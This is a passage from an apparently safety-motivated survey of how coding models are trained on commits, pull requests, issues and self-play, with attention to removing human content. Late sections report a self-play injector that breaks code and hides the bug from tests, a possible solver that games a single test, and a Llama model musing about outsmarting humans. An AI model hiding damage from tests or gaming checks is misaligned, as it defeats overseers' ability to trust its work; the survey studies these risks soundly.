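How much the exercises helped is unknown. *Seed-Coder* compares training with and without its quality filter for code files, but apparently not with and without commits. The exercises appeared only in the last trillion of the model's 6 trillion training tokens, together with other material that ByteDance had selected for quality, so the model's good results can't be credited to the exercises.

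### Kimi-Dev: messages as reasoning

*Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a 72-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The researchers gave a finished general model about 150 billion tokens of midtraining, drawn largely from GitHub pull requests that maintainers had accepted. They used the same kind of raw material in two forms.

In the first form, about 50 billion tokens, Yang and colleagues merged all the commits of a pull request into one final patch. This removed the individual commit messages, but the data still contains a lot of human content. The model's input includes the text of the related issue, or the title of the pull request if there is no issue. If the issue had a discussion, they put it at the start of the answer, so the model is trained to produce the discussion as well as the patch. They hoped this would strengthen the model's reasoning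 about edits.

The second form, about 20 billion tokens, keeps the commits of a pull request in order, each with its message. Yang and colleagues treat each message as reasoning and the edit as the action that follows from it. They expect the merged patches to help a model that must give its whole answer at once, and the commit sequences to help an agent that works step by step with tools. They add that messages can also improve the reasoning of a model that answers at once.

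The team removed developers' signatures and GitHub usernames from the sequences for ethical reasons. They don't list this step for the merged patches, although issue discussions contain many usernames.

Commit messages also went into the synthetic part of the data. For some pull requests, the team rewrote the commits as a simulated agent session, turning each message into a thought and each edit into a tool call. These sessions are part of about 10 billion tokens of simulated agent work, which the model saw four times. The simulated agent has instructions to avoid apologies and thanks, but a message like Dev's would enter the session with its apology unless some other filter caught it.

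Yang and colleagues stopped midtraining at 50, 100 and about 150 billion tokens and fine-tuned each version on the same 2,000 examples. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose with each increase in midtraining data. They didn't train separate versions on merged patches and on commit sequences, so their expectations for each type of data are untested. The finished model solved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified, but only after reinforcement learning and with 40 candidate patches and 40 candidate tests for each problem.

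### How much text a history adds

Messages are a tiny part of a commit corpus. In CommitPack, the average message is 8.7 words long and comes with two versions of a file, each about 3,270 words long. Nearly all the text to filter would therefore be in the files, which contain repeated text.

For *Git History Is a Pangenome*, Chopra (2026), who works at the software company GitLab, added up every version of every file in a random sample of 306 active repositories. The history of a typical repository held the equivalent of 19 copies of its current code, and the history of a typical mature project held 89. About nine in ten tokens in a changed file had existed before the change. A corpus such as CommitPack, which stores the whole file before and after each commit, therefore holds the unchanged part twice.

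A tool that filters every version separately would therefore repeat much of its work. It could instead check each new passage once, with a few lines of context, and apply the result wherever the passage recurs. This would bring the amount of computation closer to that needed to filter a single snapshot.

The repetition also multiplies mistakes. If the filter misses Dev's comment about Jonas, the comment stays in every later version of the file until someone deletes it. Chopra found that lines from the bug fixes behind SWE-bench appear in a median of 18 later versions of the files they changed. An old comment that nobody has a reason to touch could easily last as long. Earlier research that Chopra cites found that models more readily memorise passages that occur more often in the training data, though it dealt with exact copies.

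A repository's history also contains text that people thought they had removed. If a developer commits a password by mistake and deletes it the next day, the password remains in the older version. In the typical repository, 23% of the text in the history belongs to files that no longer exist.

Deduplication, which groups near-identical files and keeps one of each group, helps only partly. When Chopra ran BigCode's script across all versions, about two copies of the current code remained. The script ignores dates, so it kept the current version of only 52% of the files. An older version may still contain the deleted password. Sorting the versions newest first raised the share to 94% and added very little text.

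Deduplication makes no sense for a model that is meant to learn from edits. StarCoder uses a simpler remedy, which Chopra recommends for such corpora. In 80% of cases, the training text includes only the change and at most 32 lines around it. This keeps the model from learning to copy and leaves out most of the old comments.

### Writing the message from the change

A language model can read an edit and write a new message for it, so someone building a corpus could replace all the original messages. This would often lose little. *CommitLLM* (2026), which fine-tunes a small model for this task, claims that most developers either write no meaningful message or write something like "fix" or "update stuff". It gives no count, but CommitPack's list of stock messages also suggests that such messages are common.

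Like a generated comment, a generated message can't give a reason that isn't visible in the code. Here are three invented cases:

| Change | Developer's message | Message written from the change alone |
|---|---|---|
| `usr_nme` becomes `user_name` | Correct misspelt variable | Rename `usr_nme` to `user_name` |
| Dev's fix | Keep reminders at local time when clocks change | Set next reminder to breakfast time on the next local day |
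| `timeout = 30` becomes `timeout = 90` | Stop logging people out when the ferry's wifi is slow | Raise timeout from 30 to 90 |

The first message loses nothing. The second leaves out the clock change, although a capable model might guess it. The third leaves out the ferry, which no model could recover from the code. A programmer who later reads "Raise timeout from 30 to 90" can't tell what would go wrong if they set it back to 30.

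The generated messages also change what a model practises, because they state the solution, whereas a developer's message often states the problem. In ByteDance's exercise, a model given "Raise timeout from 30 to 90" only has to find the right line and change a number. Given the original message, it has to infer that a slow connection needs a longer timeout. SWE-bench tasks mostly begin with a problem, so a model trained on generated messages would get less practice in the kind of inference those tasks require. It might well become better at following precise instructions, which is what Muennighoff and colleagues wanted from CommitPackFT.

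Losing the ferry serves the safety aim because it is a fact about users. But many reasons that the edit doesn't show are purely technical. If the developer had raised the timeout because the database takes up to 80 seconds to restart, a generator that sees only the edit would lose that reason too. As with comments, a rewriter that also reads the original message could keep the technical reasons and remove the facts about users.

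Research on generated commit messages supports the view that the reason for an edit has to come from outside the edit. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* reports that a system called ExGroFi gave better reasons when it could also read the linked issue, and that matching the developer's intention remains an open problem. The usual scores don't reliably measure how good the messages are, because they count the words a generated message shares with the developer's own, so an excellent message scores badly if the developer wrote only "fix".

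A better measure, based on Muennighoff and colleagues' test for explanations, would be to give a model the old code and the generated message and check whether it can reproduce the change. Even this would favour messages that spell out the edit, and it would not penalise messages that omit the reason for it.

No one seems to have trained the same model with developers' commit messages, with generated ones and with none. This comparison would take little compute with CommitPackFT, since 5,000 commits were enough to measurably affect bug fixing. Testing the effect of messages in pretraining would require training new models from scratch.

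## Issue threads and code reviews: two pull-request corpora

A commit message is usually one programmer's note about a change. Issue threads and pull requests also involve the user who wants the change and the reviewers who decide whether the project accepts it. In 2026, two groups described midtraining on such records. Researchers at King's College London, Microsoft Research Asia and other institutes built a corpus called Clean-PR, and Nvidia explained how it prepares its Nemotron models for coding. Their experiments give some idea of what the discussions contribute, although neither group wanted to remove people from the data.

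### What Clean-PR removes and what it adds

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, collected 16.4 million pull requests from 274,000 repositories and kept 18.59% of them. A pull request could fail for several reasons at once, so the shares overlap:

| Reason for rejection | Share of raw pull requests |
|---|---|
| No core source changes | 38.06% |
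| Suspected bot activity | 25.10% |
| Not merged or approved | 24.50% |
| Original file or record of the change missing | 13.66% |
| Change could not be reproduced exactly | 4.10% |

None of these rules targets human content. The rule about bots removes automatic pull requests that raise a library's version number, which are among the least personal records on GitHub. Clean-PR also requires some human prose, with a title of at least ten characters and a description of more than 20, so it excludes a good fix if the programmer submits it without an explanation.

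The pipeline then adds text from linked issues, because developers often write only "Fixes #212" and leave the explanation in the issue. Zhu and colleagues search for such references and attach the issue's title and description to the pull request. Marta's complaint about the medicine app would therefore come in with Dev's fix, including her father's age and his heart tablets. The team numbered the usernames in a second corpus they built for comparison, but they list no such step for Clean-PR. Kumar and Garrabrant would want nearly the opposite kind of clean data.

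The last step changes the format of the edits. GitHub's usual format, the diff, locates each change by line number, which a model easily gets wrong. Clean-PR instead quotes the old lines and puts the new ones below them, with just enough context that the quoted passage occurs only once in the file. A program then applies each edit to the old file and discards the example unless the result matches the developer's version exactly.

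This left 3.05 million pull requests with 46.4 billion tokens. For training, the team kept only those that change at most five core files, with at most 2,000 from any one repository, leaving 2.0 million pull requests and 17.7 billion tokens. The average example has about 1,080 lines of code, a 60-word description and two comments, so deleting the prose would hardly shrink the corpus.

### The gain, and how much of it comes from issues

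Zhu and colleagues midtrained Qwen2.5-Coder, a code model with 32 billion parameters, and then fine-tuned it to find the right files, find the right place in them and write the fix. They tested several versions on SWE-bench with the same fixed procedure:

| Version | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Released instruct model | 10.7% | 18.3% |
| Fine-tuning only | 11.3% | 17.6% |
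| Midtraining on a StarCoder2-style corpus, then fine-tuning | 15.7% | 20.4% |
| Midtraining on Clean-PR (Python only), then fine-tuning | 22.3% | 27.8% |
| Midtraining on all of Clean-PR, then fine-tuning | 24.3% | 30.6% |

The paper's headline gains over the instruct model are 13.6 points on Lite and 12.3 on Verified. But that model never had the team's fine-tuning, so the second row is a fairer baseline, and the gain over it is 13.0 points on both.

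Human discussion alone can't explain this gain. The StarCoder2-style corpus has almost as many tokens (17.4 billion) and also includes issues and reviewers' comments, yet it added only 4.4 and 2.8 points. Midtraining on it lowered the model's score on HumanEval, which tests short problems, from 54.1% to 47.6%, while Clean-PR raised it to 59.8%. The StarCoder2-style corpus uses ordinary diffs, keeps configuration files, and stores issues apart from the pull requests that resolve them.

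An ablation on the Python part of Clean-PR separates two of these differences:

| Edit format | Text that explains the change | Lite | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old lines and new lines | Description and linked issue | 22.3% | 27.8% |
| Old lines and new lines | Description only | 20.4% | 25.7% |
| Diff | Description and linked issue | 19.1% | 24.4% |

Leaving out the linked issues lowered scores by about two points, or roughly six of the 300 problems in Lite and ten of the 500 in Verified. Switching to diffs lowered them by more than three points. The format of the edits therefore mattered more than whether the corpus included the user's report. With differences this small and one score per version, chance may account for part of either loss.

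The ablation probably understates the value of issue text. The model without linked issues was still trained on the developers' descriptions, which often summarise the problem. All versions were then fine-tuned on examples that each start from an issue, so even this model was trained on many issues. Qwen2.5-Coder's pretraining data presumably included GitHub discussions as well. The two-point difference measures the effect of removing users' reports from one middle stage of training.

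No training run left out the review comments, but the layout of the examples suggests that the comments do little for editing. Each example contains the title and description, then the old code, the edits, and finally the comments. A language model predicts each token from the tokens before it, so it can't use the comments when learning to predict the edits. The comments can help with editing only indirectly, through whatever the model learns by predicting them.

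By predicting review comments, the model learns how reviewers react to a given patch. In Kumar and Garrabrant's terms, this is knowledge of the inspectors. The missing training run would not take much compute by the field's standards. Midtraining on the Python part took about 60 hours on 32 GPUs, and fine-tuning took about 38 more.

### Nvidia's recipe

Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, describe a much larger midtraining mixture:

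| Source | Share of training tokens |
|---|---|
| Issues and pull requests | 40.8% |
| Whole repositories | 20.0% |
| Text repeated from pretraining | 20.0% |
| Agent traces | 10.0% |
| Other long documents | 5.0% |
| Multi-file edits and file histories | 3.0% |
| Build and system logs | 1.2% |

The largest part comes from 12.1 million merged pull requests, with their descriptions, linked issues and review discussions where these exist. A language model checks whether each linked issue matches the final change. It looks for seven faults, including an issue with no clear request, a fix that solves only part of the problem, and a pull request that goes far beyond the issue. The team repairs some of the faulty pairs and drops the rest.

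Like Clean-PR's rules, this favours people who explain themselves well. Pull requests without an issue must change more than three lines. Dev's fix changes exactly three, deleting one and adding two, so it would probably be kept only because Marta filed an issue.

To test the mixture, Singhal and colleagues took a Nemotron model with 30 billion parameters and midtrained it on 100 billion tokens, once with the full mixture and once without the agent traces. They call everything except the traces natural data. Both versions, and the original model, then received the same fine-tuning on another 100 billion tokens. Terminal-Bench, the third benchmark here, has 89 tasks that a model must complete on a command line. The pass@1 scores were:

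| Benchmark | No midtraining | Natural data only | Natural data and agent traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 59.7% | 60.5% | 63.5% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 55.9% | 57.1% | 59.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 22.9% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

The clear gains came from the traces. Natural data alone raised scores by about one point on each version of SWE-bench but lowered the Terminal-Bench score by more than four points, or about four tasks. Singhal and colleagues ran each comparison once and warn that differences of one or two points may be noise. After a shorter fine-tuning run of 33 billion tokens, the version with natural data scored slightly below the original model on all three benchmarks.

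The natural data looks somewhat better when the model works inside other agent programs, the software that gives it tools and returns their output. Across six such programs, the natural data raised the average SWE-bench Verified score from 48.1% to 49.9%, and adding traces raised it to 59.8%. The natural data helped in four of the six, by up to 4.7 points.

Someone who wants to strip issue threads from a corpus might take these figures as good news, but they are weak evidence for that:

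- The ablation removed the traces, and the issues stayed in both midtrained versions. Natural data also includes repositories, logs and repeated pretraining text, so the issues may have helped while something else did harm.
- The original model had finished pretraining and had read a great deal of human text. It may already have learned most of what issue threads can teach.
- Language models produced the traces, and those models had learned from human text. Many of their tasks presumably began with a real issue. A trace in which an agent works out what a confused user means can pass that skill on, even to a model that has seen few issues itself.

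The last point also applies to the fine-tuning data, which consists of about 430,000 further traces, most of them generated by the model GLM-5.2. The experiment therefore suggests only that more issue threads add little to a model that was already trained on many and will later be fine-tuned on traces from strong agents.

*daVinci-Dev* (2026) reports a similar pattern when comparing two sets of fine-tuning data, one better than the other. Its team midtrained a general 72-billion-parameter model on 68.6 billion tokens of pull requests. When the model was fine-tuned on a small public set of traces, midtraining raised its SWE-bench Verified score from 38.0% to 46.4%. With the team's own, larger set, midtraining raised the score only from 56.6% to 58.2%. Good traces can apparently replace most of what a model learns from pull requests, at least if the model that produced the traces has learned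 it from some source.

### Masking instead of deleting

Nvidia's file histories contain the authors and dates of commits, but the model never practises writing them. Singhal and colleagues mask them from the loss, together with the headers of diffs and the hashes that identify commits. The loss is the number that training tries to reduce. It is large when the model gives a low probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. With a mask *m*, which is 0 for masked tokens and 1 for all others, the loss of a text with tokens *x*₁, *x*₂, … is

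loss = − Σ *mᵢ* log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁)

Masking a token removes its term from the training loss, but the token stays in the context the model uses to predict every later token.

The mask is meant to keep the model from imitating useless text, which makes sense for a hash because nobody could predict one. It protects people only partly. In Dev's commit, it would cover his name and the time, 02:14, but the loss on file histories includes commit messages, so the model would still be trained to write "sorry, Marta". If the message ended with a sign-off line, the model would presumably be trained to predict Dev's name and email address too.

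A masked name also remains useful to the model, as an invented example shows. Suppose Dev and Jonas each make half of a project's commits, and half of Jonas's messages start with "Revert" (he is undoing somebody's work) while none of Dev's do. A model that can't see the author can only assume that one message in four starts this way, and its average loss on the question is at least 0.81 bits. A model that reads the author's name first can get this down to 0.50 bits:

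*H*(revert) − *H*(revert | author) = 0.81 − 0.50 = 0.31 bits

Here *H* is the uncertainty that remains. The difference is called mutual information, and training rewards the model for using it. Masking the loss on the author's name doesn't change this reward, because the reward comes from predicting the words after the name. The model still learns that Jonas tends to undo other people's work, even though it is never trained to predict the word "Jonas".

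Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, measured this effect with a model of about a billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on facts about fictitious writers, in one version with the writers' names masked, and then asked questions about them:

| Training | Answers that contain a name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
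| Ordinary | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% |

The untrained model mostly copied names from the questions. The model trained with masked names almost never named anyone, usually writing "he" or "she" instead. It still learned facts about people and kept about 70% of the improvement in correct answers.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues continued a model's pretraining with toxic Reddit posts mixed in and masked the toxic sentences. This model recognised toxicity better and produced less of it than one trained on the same posts without masking. By analogy, a model trained with every angry issue masked might become quite good at recognising angry users.

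Two other papers support the view that much of a token's effect comes from its role as context. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) describes a test that replaced some correct tokens with predictable wrong ones. Masking the loss at those positions repaired none of the damage. Marking the wrong tokens as unreliable, so that the model could take this into account when reading them, repaired about 40%. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses the same property in a safety method. Its team masked the loss on an invented marker word so that the model would respond to the word without producing it. This model behaved more safely than one trained without the mask.

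Masking is therefore a reasonable privacy measure, since it makes a model less likely to repeat names. But it does little for Kumar and Garrabrant's purpose, which requires deleting or replacing the text.

Masking need not reduce coding skill and can improve it. Singhal and colleagues trained a model on agent traces, which contain long tool outputs such as test logs. The model solved 37.8% of SWE-bench Verified when they masked these outputs, compared with 27.5% when they trained it to predict them as well as the agent's actions. A developer could also mask issue threads and reviews, so that the model would learn to understand complaints without learning to write them. OctoPack's small experiment with masked commit messages suggests that this would do little harm to coding skill.

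### The value of review comments

Many code review comments teach little about programming. *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments* (2026) examined 383 code-comment pairs from existing training sets and found 184 (48%) unsuitable. Most of the comments in these pairs asked for no change or referred to something outside the code shown, such as an earlier remark. Thanks, questions and acknowledgements are a normal part of a review, but they don't show a model what was wrong with the code.

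Careful selection in *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Analyze Multiple Dimensions of Code Review* (2025) reduced 12.15 million review comments, all of which had led to a change in the code, to 12,881 examples, about one in a thousand. Part of the reduction came from excluding less active projects, regardless of the comments themselves.

*daVinci-Dev* comes closest to testing the effect of including reviews in training data. It uses two sets of pull requests. The larger set covers Python and appears from its description to have no review comments. The smaller set covers many languages and includes developers' comments and reviews. Adding the smaller set to a mixture that already contained the larger one raised the SWE-bench Verified score from 53.6% to 56.1% for a 32-billion-parameter model and from 57.8% to 58.5% for a 72-billion-parameter model.

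The reviews may have contributed to these gains, but the second set also had 26.7 billion more tokens, more languages, more popular projects and a different edit format. The team attributes the gains to scale and diversity. It also acknowledges that it did not remove developers' identities from this set and that the model could memorise contributors' names.

The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes another corpus of more than two million examples from merged pull requests. The corpus joins several rounds of review into long documents to teach the model to connect distant pieces of information. The report doesn't compare this with training on shorter examples or without the reviews.

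### Learning to repair or learning to read a request

A model could well learn to repair software from discussion. A good issue includes steps to reproduce a fault and the program's output, and commenters may trace the fault to its cause in the thread below. The code change shows only the end of this process. Reviews contain reasons why a plausible fix is wrong, which are even rarer. The rejected version often disappears before the merge, so training only on finished code leaves out both the mistake and the objection to it. The two points that Clean-PR lost without linked issues fit this view.

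They fit the other view at least as well, because a model can score higher on SWE-bench by understanding issues better. Finding the right file is a large part of the task, and it depends on connecting a user's words with a programmer's. Marta writes about a reminder that comes late, while the code has a function called `next_reminder` and a time in UTC. Kuaishou's team trains this skill separately, with exercises in which the model reads an issue and only has to name the relevant files and functions.

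Some evidence also suggests that models learn to handle changes from the code itself. Singhal and colleagues used LoCoDiff, a test in which a model reads a file's complete history and writes out its final state. When multi-file edits and file histories made up half of a short midtraining run, the share of files reproduced exactly rose from 1.3% to 29.8%. These histories include commit messages, but the task is to track edits, and understanding why someone made them hardly helps.

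In *OctoLong*, Paul, Helm and colleagues (2026) trained models on code that follows function calls from one project into the libraries it uses, with no discussion attached. They report better results on understanding whole repositories and on agent tasks. But this code was only about 12% of their mixture, and the comparison mixture differed in other ways too.

The evidence favours the view that issue text mainly teaches a model to read requests, but it is weak because the same benchmark score reflects both reading requests and repairing code. Zhu and colleagues measured how often their models found the right files and lines, but they do not report these figures for the version without linked issues, which could have helped to distinguish the two skills. A clearer experiment would give that version and the full one failing tests in place of the issue. If the two-point gap disappeared, the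 linked issues had taught reading, and if it remained, they had taught repair.

A coding assistant still needs to know how to read requests, so a developer can't simply delete every issue. But the assistant may not need the whole thread to learn this. "Reminders come an hour late after the clocks change" gives a model the same problem to solve as Marta's complaint, without mentioning her father or her impatience. Nvidia already has a language model read every linked issue in full, and the same model could write such a sentence with little extra computation.

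Reviews are a better candidate for deletion than issue threads. In Clean-PR they come after the edit, so they can't inform it. About half of the reviews in the sampled training sets contain no useful information about the code, and no experiment has yet shown that training on reviews makes a model better at programming. But reviews also contain the most direct information about what reviewers will accept.

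## Self-play: learning to fix bugs without human-written issues

Clean-PR and Nvidia's midtraining mixture both depend on what people wrote about their bugs. In self-play, a model sets its own tasks and then tries to solve them, so it can practise on bugs it made itself. It learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. If the program scores attempts by running tests, nobody has to write an issue.

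### Breaking a repository and repairing it

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applied self-play to whole repositories. Its system, Self-Play SWE-RL, gets a repository and the software needed to run it, but no issues, no list of tests and no command for running the tests. One model plays two roles that differ only in their instructions: an injector that makes bugs and a solver that repairs them.

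1. The injector explores the repository, works out how to run its tests, and selects some that pass.
2. It breaks the code by deleting files or passages, or by undoing an earlier change that it finds in the git history. It also fixes anything that would stop the program from running at all, so that the bug is more than a syntax error.
3. It deletes or weakens some of the tests that now fail, which hides the bug.
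4. Automatic checks confirm that the bug is real. One check restores each changed file in turn and rejects the bug if restoring a file doesn't make any failing test pass.
5. The solver gets the broken repository without its git history, together with the test changes from step 3 in reverse. It usually makes eight separate attempts at a repair.
6. A program puts the original test files back and runs them. An attempt earns +1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise.

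A failed repair leaves the code broken in a new way, so the system can use it as another bug.

The injector's reward depends on the share *s* of attempts that succeed. It is −1 for a bug that fails the checks, −0.8 if *s* is 0 or 1, and otherwise

reward = 1 − 1.8*s*

The injector earns 0.775 for a bug that the solver repairs in one of eight attempts, but only 0.1 for a bug it repairs in four of eight. The formula is meant to encourage bugs that are hard but solvable. It made little difference, since an injector rewarded only for passing the checks did almost as well.

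### A test in place of the issue

Suppose the injector is working on the medicine app after Dev's fix. It could find his commit in the history, bring back the old line, and delete the test that would catch it. (The real system also requires a bug to affect a minimum number of files.) The solver then gets a short English request, the same for every bug, to make the code pass these changes to the tests:

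```
+ def test_reminder_after_clock_change():
+     saturday = datetime(2024, 3, 30, 8, 5, tzinfo=BERLIN)
+     sunday_breakfast = datetime(2024, 3, 31, 8, 0, tzinfo=BERLIN)
+     assert next_reminder(patient, saturday) == sunday_breakfast
```

With the old line, the reminder comes at nine on Sunday and the test fails. The solver can work out from this failure what Dev learned from Marta's issue, but it learns nothing about her father or her earlier reports. The names still contain a little human content.

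The test is also more precise than the issue. It names the function and gives the right answer for a particular date, while Marta knew only that the reminder was late. So the solver gets no practice in connecting a user's words with a programmer's, which is probably much of what issue threads teach. The solver could even pass by writing code that handles only that date. Wei and colleagues saw no such cheating, but they suggest keeping some tests hidden from the solver in future.

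Wei and colleagues also tried to have the model write an issue for each of its bugs. The issues copied the tests, made little sense, and became more and more alike. They blame the model's limited command of language and a reward that can't measure the quality of prose.

### Gains on issues that self-play never showed

The starting model was CWM-sft, a version of Meta's 32-billion-parameter Code World Model from before Meta trained it with reinforcement learning. After about 2.5 billion tokens of self-play training, its score rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro. As a comparison, Wei and colleagues also trained CWM-sft on the same repositories using issues that people had written or edited, plus the matching tests. The self-play model scored higher than this one on both benchmarks throughout training.

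Both benchmarks describe their tasks in human-written issues, which the model never saw during self-play. The model must have been able to read such issues before self-play, which then improved how it fixed the bugs they described. This is good evidence that a developer can train a model to fix bugs separately from teaching it to read issues.

The result is weaker evidence that issue text is useless at this stage, because the two runs also used different bugs. The comparison run had a fixed set of real bugs, while self-play kept making new ones as the model improved. A model trained only on bugs saved from earlier self-play did worse than one trained with full self-play, although neither run used issue text. The steady supply of new tasks may explain much of self-play's lead. A fairer comparison would use the same human-reported bugs in both runs, with issue text in one and failing tests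 in the other.

### Less human input, and more

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, went further and did without repositories. Their model invents short Python programs, starting from a single example, a function that returns its input unchanged. Each task hides one part of a program, its input and its output, and the model has to find the missing part:

- In deduction, it predicts the output from the program and the input.
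- In abduction, it finds an input that produces the given output.
- In induction, it writes a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs.

Running the programs in Python provides the correct answers. Self-play raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model's average score on three coding benchmarks from 56.6% to 61.6%. The best comparison model trained on selected coding problems reached 61.3%.

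Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-growth*, used more human input and a stronger model than Wei and colleagues. They began with 101 resolved issues from 92 repositories. For each one, they applied the developer's fix and had an injector read the issue and create a new bug. A student model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, then tried to repair it four times. If any attempt failed, a teacher model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, tried too.

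If the student always failed a task and the teacher solved it at least twice, the student trained on the teacher's repairs. It then tried again, and tasks it solved sometimes, but less often than the teacher, were used for reinforcement learning. After two rounds, its score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 27.7% to 31.7%. Part of this gain came from a warm-up on successful work by another strong model, Kimi-K3. Without the warm-up, the student reached 30.5%.

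Liang and colleagues also ran their own version of Self-Play SWE-RL on the same student, which reached only 29.1%. The student had already scored 28.2% after the warm-up, so self-play added about 0.9 points, less than the variation between repeated evaluations. The small scale may be the reason, since Wei and colleagues used 512 GPUs for a typical run. But Wei and colleagues' gain of 7.8 points may also not carry over to other models.

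Human text remains in all three systems:

| System | Starting model | Repositories | Teacher and other help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Play SWE-RL | CWM-sft, which can already read issues | Real projects with their comments and documentation; the injector may also read commit messages | No teacher |
| SWE-growth | Qwen3-Coder, a finished coding assistant | Real projects, 101 issues and the developers' fixes | Qwen3.6 and Kimi-K3, which presumably learned from human text too |
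| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1, language models with ordinary pretraining | None | No teacher; instructions in English and one tiny program |

The injector in Self-Play SWE-RL has instructions to search commit messages for words such as "fix" and "crash". When searching the medicine app's commits, it could well read "sorry, Marta", which the solver would never see.

In Absolute Zero, the starting model is almost the only source of human content. Zhao and colleagues removed all comments from the first set of programs, but the trained models often wrote step-by-step plans as comments anyway. In what the team calls an "uh-oh moment", a Llama model reasoning about a task wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The model was doing Python puzzles, so this idea probably came from its earlier training. Self-play adds little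 new knowledge about people, but it doesn't remove what the model already has.

Kumar and Garrabrant would probably also worry that the injector in Self-Play SWE-RL practises breaking software and hiding the damage from the tests, with instructions to leave no hint of what it did. This skill requires no knowledge of people, but an overseer is unlikely to want a model to have it. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that someone could misuse it to produce vulnerable code.

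### The pull away from realistic bugs

Tests can show that code is broken, but not whether a programmer would ever break it that way. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) studied how this limitation affects self-play on short Python functions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder to make and repair bugs, then tested it on bugs from four sources: people, people editing a model's faulty code, and two language models. Ordinary self-play improved performance at first, but performance later fell, especially on bugs people had made or edited.

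The team then added 900 reference bugs from the same four sources. They mixed these into the solver's tasks and rewarded the injector for making similar ones. The average repair rates were:

| Training | Bugs repaired |
|---|---|
| None | 25.8% |
| Ordinary self-play | 29.1% |
| Self-play with reference bugs | 36.1% |

In this experiment the solver also read a description of what the function should do, so it says little about models that can't read.

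Wei and colleagues found something similar in whole repositories. When they simply asked the injector for bugs, it made trivial one-line changes, and the solver learned the least. Deleting larger pieces of code worked better, and combining deletions with changes from the project's history worked best.

They also show that, in theory, an injector could stop the solver from learning altogether. It could make a program fail at random, just often enough to earn a good reward, and scramble the rest of the code so that nobody could find the cause. They advise keeping the injector close to real code and not letting self-play run too far.

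Limiting human content therefore involves a tradeoff. Realistic bugs make better training material, but they contain information about how programmers make mistakes, and Kumar and Garrabrant warn that a system can use such information to predict its overseers' mistakes. Some of the benefit seems possible without human-made bugs, because training with reference bugs from language models alone also works better than ordinary self-play, although those models had learned to program from human code.

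### New skill or old skill

The main objection to these results is that self-play may only bring out skills the model already learned from human text. If so, a developer who removed that text from pretraining would lose those skills, and self-play could not restore them.

The way these systems learn gives the objection some force. SWE-growth compares several attempts at the same task and gives each one credit according to how far its reward lies above or below the group's average. If all attempts fail, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing. For a task that the model solves with probability *p*, the chance that *G* attempts include both a success and a failure is

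P(mixed) = 1 − *p*^*G* − (1 − *p*)^*G*

With four attempts, the chance of getting both a success and a failure is 68% if the model solves the task a quarter of the time, but only about 4% if it solves it once in a hundred tries. In a trial with 63 generated bugs, Liang and colleagues found that the student failed every attempt on 47 and solved every attempt on three, so without the teacher it could learn from only the other 13. A model trained on a stripped corpus might start with a much lower success rate and would need very easy tasks at first. Absolute Zero at least allows for this, since it begins with a trivial program and rewards tasks that the model can sometimes solve.

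SWE-growth used little training, which also suggests that the training mostly brought out skill the model already had. In the first full round, the student trained on 36 recorded actions in five small updates, followed by nine reinforcement learning updates. Fourteen small updates can hardly teach a 30-billion-parameter model much about software.

Liang and colleagues point out that after one round the student solved 20 of 688 benchmark tasks that neither the teacher nor the original student had solved. This is weak evidence of new skill, because a model that fails a task once may solve it on the next try. The student solved 65 tasks that it had failed before the round, but it also failed 44 that it had solved before. A better test would give the original student a few hundred attempts at each of the 20 tasks. Any it never solved would be much stronger evidence of learning.

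Runs from weaker models could also help settle the question. Zhao and colleagues tried four that differ in size or family, and these are the average scores before and after self-play:

| Starting model | Coding, before | Coding, after | Maths, before | Maths, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5% | 31.6% | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.2% | 54.9% | 18.8% | 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6% | 61.6% | 23.9% | 39.1% |
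| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0% | 63.6% | 20.2% | 43.0% |

They conclude that stronger models gain more, but this is true mainly of maths. The coding gains range from 3.1 to 5.0 points, with no clear trend by model size. In maths, the largest model more than doubled its score after practising only on Python programs. It can't have learned much geometry or algebra from them, so most of this gain probably came from using knowledge it already had. The coding gains could be partly new skill, since the tasks at least train a model to follow a program step by step.

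Even Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest coder in the table, had ordinary pretraining on a great deal of human text, so it can't stand in for a model that has read little about people. Nobody seems to have tried self-play on such a model. One trained from scratch on code alone would be the obvious place to start.

Wei and colleagues themselves doubt that self-play without outside material can teach a model anything beyond what it already knows and the rules of its environment. In their view, someone who could interact only with Python might master the language but would never discover what real projects contain. Self-Play SWE-RL gives the model more to learn from because it uses real repositories. The model may learn something new about how large programs fit together, but the experiments can't distinguish this from better use of what it already knew.

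So far, the evidence supports replacing human-written issues with self-play late in training, but not replacing human text in pretraining.

### Testing a model that cannot read a bug report

Failing tests can also replace the issues in evaluations of a model trained on a stripped corpus. Every SWE-bench task comes with tests that fail before the developer's fix and pass afterwards. An evaluator could show the model some of these tests, much as Wei and colleagues do in training, and use the rest for grading.

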